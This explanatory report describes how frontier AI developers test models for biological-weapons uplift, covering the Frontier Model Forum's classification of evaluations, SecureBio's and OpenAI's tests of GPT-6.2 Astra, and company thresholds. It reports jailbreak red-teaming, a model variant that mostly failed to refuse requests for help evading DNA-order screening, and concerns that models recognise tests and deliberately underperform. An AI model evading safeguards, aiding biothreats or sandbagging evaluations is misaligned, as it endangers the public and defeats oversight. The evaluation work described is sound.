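# How frontier AI developers classify and carry out biosafety evaluations

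## What a biosafety evaluation of an AI model is

A biosafety evaluation tests what an AI model can do in biology and whether that ability could help someone cause serious biological harm. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before they release a model and use the results to decide what protections it needs. Some tests are fixed sets of questions that a computer can mark. In others, biologists question the model as an attacker might, or volunteers attempt scientific tasks with and without its help.

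### The worry

Making a biological weapon takes information, materials, equipment and practical skill. A language model supplies information. Developers worry that it could help someone with no scientific training try to create a threat that specialists already understand, or help a trained biologist attempt something worse than they could manage alone.

How much a model helps probably depends on who is using it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that a person with some university biology may gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Specialists working in their own field mostly gain speed and breadth. A state programme may gain little relative to what it could already do, but even a small improvement could matter a great deal because of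 the programme's staff and laboratories.

Written answers have limits, however, because laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that instructions convey poorly. Chan and colleagues read the evidence as showing that AI help makes a clear difference to work at a computer and a much smaller one at the laboratory bench, although according to one analysis they cite, the practical barrier is overstated. Weapons work also uses many of the same materials and methods as ordinary medical research, so a dangerous request can look like a legitimate one, and no test removes this difficulty.

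### The main terms

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other available resources, such as internet search. OpenAI made this comparison a design principle in an early study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, reasoning that a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine would find. Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean the capacity of AI systems to carry out complex research faster and with less human expertise. A model can have a lot of uplift in this second sense even if no one has tested whether people do better with it than with other resources.

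A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability described in the framework at which the developer promises further assessment or stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for biology, High and Critical.

Safeguards are the protections that developers build into and around a model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add outside protections such as classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor requests and answers and block the hazardous ones. A safeguard evaluation tests whether these protections work, rather than what the model could do without them. Developers report both kinds of result in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards.

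Many biologists would call the subject of these evaluations biosecurity rather than biosafety. Chan and colleagues explain that biologists use "biosecurity" for preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents, and "biosafety" for preventing accidents in legitimate research. By these definitions, most of what developers test for is biosecurity. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the research organisation GovAI, makes the same distinction and criticises work on AI risk for concentrating on misuse and paying too little attention to accidents.

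The industry's term probably comes from the AI side. Developers call any test for dangerous capabilities a "safety evaluation", and a safety evaluation in biology easily becomes a "bio safety" one. Usage is inconsistent. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, refers to the "biosafety" of AI models on one page and to "biosecurity considerations" in a later brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). The academic Stephen Turner titled his notes on OpenAI's latest biology tests *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

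### The organisations involved

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded that industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. In a joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and benchmarks and on a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined later. According to its *Membership* page, the Forum is a non-profit, and applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and that they have a record of commitment to safety.

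The Forum has a separate programme for biology. According to the programme's page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream*, the Forum wants its members to agree on how an attack might unfold, how to test for the relevant abilities, which safeguards to use, and where to set thresholds. Staff of the member companies do much of this work, with outside virologists, bioengineers and specialists in pandemic preparedness. The Forum publishes sparingly, and only after domain experts have reviewed the material, because true information about AI and biological threats can itself help someone cause harm (an "information hazard"). Between December 2024 and July 2025 it issued four biology briefs, on types of evaluation, reporting, thresholds and safeguards. The brief on AI agents followed in July 2026.

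Specialist evaluators outside the companies, such as SecureBio, write their own biology tests and run them on models that developers share before launch. Governments also test models through the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, which jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. The institutes are now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute, respectively.

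### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text and then fine-tunes it to follow instructions. Tests for dangerous abilities reveal the most just after that, before the developer adds safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* calls tests at this stage "maximal capability evaluations", which aim to find the upper limit of what the model can do. If a model refuses a question, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered, and an attacker might get past the refusal or steal the model. Testers may therefore use every available technique, including further fine-tuning and software that lets the model use tools. However, the Forum advises them to assume a specific attacker, such as a thief with a copy of the model but little computing power, rather than one with unlimited resources.

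The developer uses the result to judge how dangerous the model could be and what safeguards it needs. After adding them, the developer tests the model again, mainly by trying different prompts, and uses those results to help decide whether to release it. The Forum recommends repeating the safeguard tests whenever the developer changes the safeguards or the training data, fine-tunes the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger product.

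For example, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October, 22 days before the launch, and tested several variants of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards, one had its classifiers switched off but kept any refusals OpenAI had trained into it, and others had the full protections of the public release.

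SecureBio found that Astra was a strong model but not a large advance on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. With classifiers off, Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, compared with 21.6% for human experts. It scored about three points higher than its predecessor on that test but did worse on two of the other benchmarks. These scores exclude any question the model refused, so they reflect what it knows but give little indication of what an ordinary user could get from it.

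The safeguard tests found a more pressing problem with requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request in SecureBio's benchmark, even with their classifiers off. The first GPT-6.2 variant that SecureBio tested this way refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so a member of the public would have been blocked anyway. SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter because a determined user might get past the classifiers and because developers switch them off for some trusted customers.

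SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. Such a schedule allows enough time for automated benchmarks and questioning by experts, but hardly enough for a laboratory study with volunteers.

OpenAI meanwhile ran and commissioned its own tests. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, describes one group of evaluations for judging whether the model has reached the High threshold in biology and another for judging whether it has reached Critical. Some of the other tests are exploratory. Turner describes two of them. In one, the model had to predict whether experiments would support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In the other, it had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory project on harmless organisms.

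OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI had already given the previous generation the same rating in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, where it explained that it had matched its safeguards to each model's capabilities. The rating turns a test result into an obligation that OpenAI set for itself.

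Developers also attack their own safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests that tried to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into giving help it had learned to refuse. One used a fixed set of hostile prompts, some of them about biology. In the other, automated attackers adjusted their approach after each reply, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt. OpenAI ran both tests without its classifiers, so the results cover only one layer of the product's protection.

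### How the practice arose

The practice in roughly its present form dates from GPT-4. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month. More than 50 took part, including experts in biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the model in March 2023, compares an early version that had minimal safeguards with the version OpenAI launched, and uses the early one to judge the underlying risk. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) called the card "unusually explicit".

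Its findings on weapons were mixed. The experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and in some cases GPT-4 saved several hours of research with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, particularly the longer ones. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone would not let anyone build such a weapon, but that it could help people gather hard-to-find public information faster and make that information easier for non-experts to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise was not comprehensive, and that its choice of experts, most of whom had ties to English-speaking Western countries, had probably influenced what they looked for.

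The comparison with search engines was a rough measure of uplift, and more careful ones followed. In its early warning study, OpenAI compared 100 participants, some with GPT-4 and the internet and others with the internet alone. The experts in the GPT-4 group used a version that did not refuse biological questions. Chan and colleagues describe the result as at most a mild gain in accuracy, too small to be statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between teams' attack plans made with and without a language model. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

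In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to biological and other weapons. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the UK government's press release, each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating when a severe risk would become "intolerable". If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. The commitments were voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* report noted, and each company would set its own thresholds, taking advice from governments and others. At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, including biological weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to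 deepen work on severe AI risks*.

More companies had signed by February 2025, and every member of the Frontier Model Forum has since described its safeguards in a framework, according to the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). The companies had made similar promises but had no shared terms for the tests behind them. The Forum first tried to supply these in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* (July 2024), which advised developers to involve subject experts and to test the finished product as well as the bare model. Its first brief on biology, published on 20 December 2024, sorted evaluations by their method and by the kind of biological ability they examine. The brief also listed 18 public documents that described or mentioned such tests, three from 2023 and 15 from 2024.

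### Who should judge

Developers still decide for themselves what a test result means, and one view is that they should. On this view, each company sets thresholds in its own framework, judges its own models against them and strengthens its safeguards when a model comes close to one. OpenAI offers its own conduct as an example. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, wider testing, work with external experts and tighter security.

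Others want outsiders to check the companies' work. OpenAI's change to GPT-6.2 Astra after hearing from SecureBio supports their case, although SecureBio could test the model only because OpenAI let it.

Others want the law to require testing, or at least don't want to rely on voluntary promises. Raj Panjabi argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that there must be clear triggers for action before a crisis. European Union law already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* objects that the rules give companies so much discretion over methods, baselines and reporting that regulators struggle to compare results across companies.

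## The Frontier Model Forum's classification of tests

Readers need to know what kind of test each company ran before they can compare two companies' results. The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, classifies each test by method (how evaluators carry it out) and by domain (the ability they want to measure). A single test can combine methods or cover several domains.

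### Methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to different models and score the same way each time. Software usually scores the answers, although experts sometimes do. The Forum includes three kinds of benchmark: questions that test knowledge, tasks that a model must carry out as an agent (over many steps, using software tools), and harmful requests that a model should refuse.

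Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues quote the definition at the start of their own work on benchmarks, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (2025). They consider the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) Benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024, the most relevant earlier example. Its 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity are a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so a high score suggests that a model has such knowledge. This approach let the designers avoid publishing the most dangerous material.

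In a red-team exercise, experts question a model as an attacker might and adapt their approach to its answers. The Forum sees these exercises mainly as a way to check whether safeguards hold against someone trying to beat them, and to find risks that benchmark questions don't yet cover. For instance, Gopal and colleagues used a red-team exercise in 2023 to examine whether releasing the weights of future models (the numbers that define a model) would give many people access to pandemic agents. People ran most of these exercises when the Forum wrote its brief, but OpenAI now uses automated attackers as well.

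In a controlled study, researchers assign participants, usually at random, to use either the model or an alternative such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. The task can take place on a computer ("in silico") or in a wet lab, a physical laboratory where people handle biological materials. Controlled studies measure uplift more directly than any other method in the scheme. They can overlap with red-teaming. The Forum lists RAND's study of attack planning under both headings because the teams it compared played attackers.

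### Domains

Scientific knowledge, the simplest of the four domains, covers the facts and concepts of biology. BioLLM-Bench, a 2023 benchmark on bioinformatics, belongs at least partly in this domain.

Scientific reasoning covers research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing the literature or interpreting a graph. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a benchmark of this kind. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced another, BioBasicsBench, in November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because benchmarks based on figures from published papers may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations that are part of everyday laboratory work.

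Hazardous biological knowledge is the detailed, specialised knowledge that someone would need for a particular step in creating a biological threat. It includes the tacit knowledge needed to work out why a step went wrong. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test belongs in this category, although ordinary virologists need many of the same answers. BioLP-bench, from 2024, is also hard to separate from tests of legitimate science. It tests whether a model understands laboratory protocols, which could count as scientific reasoning or as the practical knowledge that an inexperienced attacker lacks.

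The last domain, automated processes, concerns what a model can do by itself. Tests in this domain check whether a model that can explain an analysis can also run it from start to finish. The work may be entirely virtual or involve physical equipment. SecureBio has two such tests: ABC-Bench, a set of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer, and ABLE, in which an agent designs proteins using a biological tool.

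### The six steps of hazardous knowledge

The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six steps. "Ideation" covers help with thinking up or assessing ideas for a weapon. "Design" covers help with devising a new or more dangerous agent, for instance through specialised design software. "Acquisition" covers help with getting materials and equipment. "Build" covers help with producing an agent and preparing it for use. "Release" covers help with planning how to expose people to it. "Amplify" covers ways of making an attack's social effects worse without changing its physical effects, such as a campaign of manipulation.

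These steps come partly from the five in OpenAI's early warning study. The Forum merged two of those, growing an agent and preparing it for release, into "build" and added "design" and "amplify". The "design" step covers tests of whether a model could help a trained biologist create something new. "Amplify" fits oddly in a domain called biological knowledge, since running a manipulation campaign requires no biology.

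The division is useful because an attacker would have to complete most of these steps, and a model may be much better at some than at others. An overall score on hazardous knowledge would not show these differences.

### Why safeguard tests cut across the domains

A safeguard evaluation can cover any of the four domains, because it differs from other evaluations in the state of the model, not the subject of the questions. The same questions can measure either a model's ability or its safeguards. SecureBio used one of its benchmarks on GPT-6.2 Astra to measure both the skill of a variant without safeguards and the refusals of variants with them.

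The Forum treats "safeguard evaluation" as an extra label for some tests, not as a fifth domain. But it also uses safeguards in defining its methods. It counts refusal tests as a type of benchmark, and it distinguishes red-team exercises from benchmarks partly by their emphasis on existing safeguards. As a result, someone who reads that a company ran "a red-team exercise on hazardous knowledge" can't tell whether a weak answer came from gaps in the model's knowledge or from its safeguards.

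### Placing published tests in the grid

Combining the three methods with the four domains gives a grid of twelve cells. The 18 public documents in the brief's appendix could help fill it, but the Forum classifies them only by method, not by domain. Twelve involve benchmarks, six involve red-team exercises and six involve controlled studies, with six documents counted under two methods. Placing them by domain takes some judgement, and several are hard to place because they are system cards that mention a test without describing it in depth.

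The Forum lists Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* under both benchmarks and red-teaming. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this work did not cover biological threats, so it may not belong on the list.

The better-known tests fall roughly as follows. The grid also has a few that the Forum did not list, including the research group Active Site's 2025 wet-lab study of novices, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) have since reanalysed in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

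| Method | Scientific knowledge | Scientific reasoning | Hazardous biological knowledge | Automated processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | BioLLM-Bench | LAB-Bench, BioLP-bench, BioBasicsBench | WMDP, Virology Capabilities Test | ABC-Bench, ABLE |
| Red-team exercise | Almost none | Almost none | OpenAI's GPT-4 exercise, Gopal and colleagues, RAND | Almost none |
| Controlled study | Almost none | Almost none | OpenAI's early warning study, RAND, Active Site | Almost none |

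The hazardous knowledge column has the most entries, and benchmarks are the only method with entries in all four columns. Red-team exercises and controlled studies have almost no entries outside hazardous knowledge. Developers have since added more benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, all of which appear to be benchmarks. Four concern laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and knowledge of biological risks, and the others include tasks such as predicting a protein's function.

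The preference for benchmarks probably comes largely from how easy they are to run. Anyone with access to a model can run an existing benchmark quickly, whereas a controlled study needs volunteers, supervision and sometimes a laboratory. The authorship of the 18 documents fits this explanation. Developers produced half of them, including five of the six that involve controlled studies. Academics, non-profits and a government institute produced six of the seven that involve only benchmarks.

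Some of the empty cells are unimportant. For example, there is little point in attacking a model to extract textbook biology. A controlled study of ordinary scientific reasoning would be more valuable, because it could measure how much a model helps people who already have some training, who may gain the most.

Controlled studies of automated processes are scarce for a different reason. When a model works alone, researchers have no human participants to compare. They could still compare people who can delegate work to an agent with people who cannot, which would be closer to how an attacker would use an agent.

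Wet-lab studies such as Active Site's don't fit neatly anywhere in the grid. All four domains describe what a model knows or can do, but these studies also measure what participants can physically do in a lab. Hazardous knowledge is the closest column because the tasks resemble steps in building a threat.

### Trying the grid on GPT-6.2

OpenAI published its GPT-6.2 system card almost two years after the Forum's brief, so the card's newer tests are a fair way to check whether the Forum's classification still works. Turner identifies three as unfamiliar: Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and a simulation of laboratory work. OpenAI describes all three as exploratory.

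Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In each trial, the model receives a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The academics ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and kept the results private, so the answers are unlikely to be in the model's training data. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could help researchers decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

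Bio-Probe is a benchmark by method, though a small one, and a few surprising experiments could change its result noticeably. It would also lose much of its value for testing later models once the academics publish. Its domain is closest to scientific reasoning, but the Forum's examples of reasoning, such as reviewing literature and reading graphs, involve understanding existing work, while Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which work will succeed. The Forum doesn't mention this ability in any of its domains, though it could save an attacker many failed experiments.

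In EUREKA-Bench, OpenAI gives a model a prediction problem in computational biology and requires it to develop and implement a new method. The problems concern enzyme function, molecular properties, protein stability, gene regulation and the interactions between bacterial viruses and their hosts. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy on results that the model has not seen, and grades its originality separately. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity might lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee, and that originality on a problem with a checkable answer is a reasonable proxy for that creativity.

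This test falls between two domains, because developing a method takes scientific reasoning, while writing and running it without help is an automated process. The originality grade doesn't fit either domain very well. A model that competently applies known techniques could score highly on every other test of reasoning and still do badly on this one.

The simulated laboratory test comes from an outside organisation, Sequitur Research. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design two levels of checks on its initial findings. The project would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, and it received no guidance once a run had started.

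The domain is clearly automated processes, but the method is harder to classify. No expert played an attacker, and no group of people did the same work for comparison. "Benchmark" is the closest label, although one long project is very different from a set of questions. The Forum also distinguishes virtual tests from physical ones, and this test was a virtual test of physical work. A simulation includes only the errors programmed into it, such as a pipette slipping, so success there may overstate what the model could do with real equipment.

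The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility that gave the model several kinds of support. A good result would therefore be better evidence of what a state programme could do with the model than of what someone working in a garage could do, but the grid does not show this. OpenAI says it does not yet have even an indicative threshold for a worrying result on this test.

Turner describes how the three tests work but gives no scores for them. For the biology tests as a whole, Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports slightly worse results than before on the tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold and a small net improvement on those for Critical. Mowshowitz doubts that the model has reached Critical but is not confident, partly because of a general worry that models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. OpenAI did find that GPT-6.2 Astra showed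 more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. A classification by method and domain can't capture this problem, which could affect results for any combination of the two.

OpenAI also tried a new kind of red-team exercise, and this one has a published result. Two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of the model without safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts, to see whether it would come up with sensitive ideas about existing or new threats. They imitated an attacker with no specialised knowledge who is looking for something to attempt. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas.

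The exercise belongs under red-teaming and hazardous knowledge, at the ideation step. It fits the classification better than the other three tests do, although the Forum's definition of red-teaming emphasises testing safeguards, which OpenAI had removed. The result is also harder to interpret because the testers were experts. They could recognise a dangerous idea that a beginner would overlook, but they kept their prompts simple and so gave the model little of the help that a trained attacker could have given it.

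### Other ways to classify the same tests

The Frontier Model Forum's general taxonomy of pre-deployment evaluations, which applies to every kind of risk, deals with safeguards more neatly. It keeps the same three methods but replaces the domain with the evaluator's objective, which may be to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, check its safeguards, or measure uplift. Under this taxonomy, OpenAI's ideation exercise is a red-team exercise meant to measure maximal capability. Its safeguard tests on GPT-6 Astra have a different objective, even though they also involved simulated attackers.

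The general taxonomy also separates safeguard tests that apply to any subject from those that cover only one. An evaluator might look for a single trick that gets past all of a model's protections, or check only whether the model withholds information that would help someone create a new pathogen. A developer's safeguards could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

The scheme handles uplift poorly. The Forum treats a controlled trial as a method and an uplift study as an objective, but it says that uplift studies typically use controlled trials, so the two labels usually go together. The general taxonomy also doesn't include a test's domain, so it can't distinguish a test of textbook biology from one about building a weapon. A full description of a biology test needs a method, a domain and an objective, which requires both of the Forum's schemes.

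OpenAI sorts the biology tests in its GPT-6.2 system card by whether they bear on its High threshold, its Critical threshold or neither. This shows which results could have changed the model's rating. The Forum's labels do not show this, but they work across companies that set different thresholds.

Ackerman and colleagues start with the attacker's work instead of the model's abilities. They limited their pilot to bacterial threats. Ten experts helped them divide an attack into nine categories and 27 smaller elements, and then identified 117 tasks. These experts' past and present employers include the White House science office, the FBI and several universities. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask while attempting the tasks. The researchers discarded questions that were unclear, easy to answer without AI or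 about terrorism in general, merged overlapping ones, and kept 1,361. They left turning these into prompts for later papers, so this one contains no scores for any model.

Their main complaint about existing benchmarks is that the questions are unconnected. A model might get 75% of the practical questions wrong, but if the 25% it gets right amount to fairly complete instructions for one task, its low score would understate the danger. Conversely, if ten or twenty questions all depend on the same skill, a modest improvement in that skill looks like a large advance. Grouping questions by task makes both problems easier to spot.

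The same objection applies less strongly to the Forum's grid. Its six steps sort hazardous knowledge by stage, but the Forum has no way to record whether a model's correct answers within a stage combine into anything usable.

The framework also covers more than biology. Four of its nine categories concern deciding to seek a biological weapon, choosing a target, enhancing an attack's effects and avoiding detection. They account for 397 of the 1,361 questions, or 29%. Ackerman and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks neglect these matters, even though they found in earlier experiments that models could give a lot of operational help. The Forum covers enhancement under "amplify" but has no separate step for choosing a target or avoiding detection. It does have a step for designing new agents, which none of the nine categories specifically covers.

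### Attackers and the strength of evidence

The largest gap in the Forum's scheme is that it does not specify the attacker. Ackerman and colleagues contrast a small group of extremists, who would probably want a simple biological agent and ask basic questions, with a state programme that would ask about advanced techniques. They expect low-skilled attackers to be more likely to attempt an attack and to gain more from a model's help. The same answer could greatly help the extremists but be useless to the state, so a test result means little without a specified attacker.

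The Forum does not classify tests by attacker in either its general taxonomy or its biology brief. It does, however, advise evaluators in the taxonomy to assume a specific attacker, and it ended the brief by promising to map particular threats onto the classification to find gaps.

Ackerman and colleagues only partly fill this gap themselves. They had people without biological training write some of the questions, but they don't label tasks by the attacker's skill. Their labels cover whether a task is essential, whether it is technical or operational, and which agents, objectives and routes it applies to. The question-writers without biological training were also imperfect stand-ins for attackers, because they were graduate students and people of similar ability, some of whom studied terrorism. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, saying that as far as they know, nobody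 who designs such benchmarks has ever planned a biological attack.

The Forum also gives no explicit guidance on how much weight each kind of evidence deserves. Its definitions suggest an order, describing benchmarks as giving "baseline indications" of ability and controlled studies as giving a "grounded assessment" of a model's effect on people. In the grid, however, a multiple-choice quiz and a randomised laboratory trial count equally. Studies that share a method can also differ widely. Participants in one controlled study may write plans at a computer while those in another handle cultures in a laboratory, and only the laboratory work tests whether people can carry out a model's instructions. The documents in the appendix range from detailed research papers to system cards that mention a test only briefly, so a cell with several entries may hold less evidence than a cell with one.

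## The developers' case for thresholds that each company sets and judges

The Frontier Model Forum's labels describe a test, but a result has no consequences until someone decides how much ability is too much. Each developer currently decides this for its own models. There are serious arguments for this approach, although not every developer thinks it should last.

### Why developers want to judge for themselves

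Developers know their models better than anyone else. They can test a version without safeguards and compare it with its predecessors. Outsiders depend on whatever access the developer grants, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. Some useful evidence comes from customers' ordinary use, which only the developer can see. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

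Testing methods also change quickly. Anthropic calls its framework a "living document" and has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic says it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore wants developers to make a strong overall argument for safety and does not tie the decision to a particular test. A regulation built around a named benchmark would be of little use once models scored near the top of it.

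Secrets are also easier to keep inside a company. OpenAI, for example, withheld the findings of its ideation exercise with GPT-6.2. Anthropic compromises by publishing reports on its models' risks with some passages removed. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to show the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading.

Voluntary frameworks also existed before the laws did. OpenAI points out that it published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before its models approached their present abilities in biology. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits such frameworks with providing a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has since published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets the new legal requirements. When it announced that document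 in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic accepts that self-regulation has limits. Until February 2026, it promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It then withdrew that promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It thinks the best way to carry out those recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

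For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. These people have better information than any regulator, but they work for a company that loses business when it delays a model.

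### Four kinds of threshold

In Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from May 2025, the industry body compares four ways to set a limit.

A risk threshold is a number, such as the highest acceptable probability of an attack that causes a given amount of harm. It is defined in terms of what people care about, but no one can estimate the risk reliably. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to derive a numerical limit for biology and found the evidence insufficient.

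A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model. A developer can calculate that amount before the model exists, but a model that took more computation to train isn't always more dangerous.

Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are a better guide to danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. They are still an indirect measure of risk, because a model could have a dangerous ability that nobody ever misuses.

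An outcome-based threshold starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert creating a biological weapon with AI help, and depends on how much the model would contribute. It is clearly connected to real harm, but writing realistic and complete scenarios is hard, and testing them is even harder.

Most companies use capability thresholds for biology, which the Forum considers a good compromise. In practice, these are hard to distinguish from outcome thresholds. For example, "the model can help a novice create a known threat" describes both an ability and a scenario, and the Forum calls the companies' shared threshold "capability or outcome-based".

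### The consensus on "non-expert uplift"

The Forum calls this shared threshold "non-expert uplift". A model reaches it when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The help might be specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or step-by-step instruction, as long as it meaningfully reduces the expertise, time or resources otherwise needed. The Forum found slight variations on this idea in the frameworks of all six member companies it examined, and discussed the idea with experts from universities and governments.

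The Forum advises companies to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, because crossing it does not mean that an attack has become likely. Information alone might not be enough to carry one out.

The companies agree less than their shared wording suggests, because each requires the uplift to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and none has defined its term. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

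They also disagree about the baseline, the set of resources with which they compare the model. If a company compares each new model with whatever is available that year, including the previous year's models, each model might add only a little even as the total help available to an attacker grows enormously. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 or 2023, captures that growth. But other things change too, and the Forum worries that a fixed year will eventually be a poor guide to the risk that a new model adds, so it leaves the choice open.

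### How the companies' wording compares

The table below gives the six companies' thresholds. Anthropic's wording is current, since the July text is the newest in the list of versions that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December. Anterola and colleagues reproduced the wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, and details of OpenAI's come from the Forum. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from the Forum's brief and date from May 2025, so those companies may have revised them. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

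| Company and date of wording | Actor | Baseline | Kind of threat | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated for this tier | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model can replace scarce world-leading specialists in a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon (baseline: the best AI models of 2023) |
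| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People with low to medium resources | None stated in the threshold | CBRN scenarios with additional harm "at severe scale" | None |
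| Meta, May 2025 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Research and tools now available to the public | Complex chemical and biological work, including in a wet lab | Uplift to highly skilled people working on novel or highly dangerous weapons |
| Microsoft, May 2025 | People with medium skill, such as a science education | None stated in the threshold | Known CBRN threats | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers to a known one for low-skilled people |
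| Amazon, May 2025 | Anyone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliable production and use of a CBRN weapon | None |

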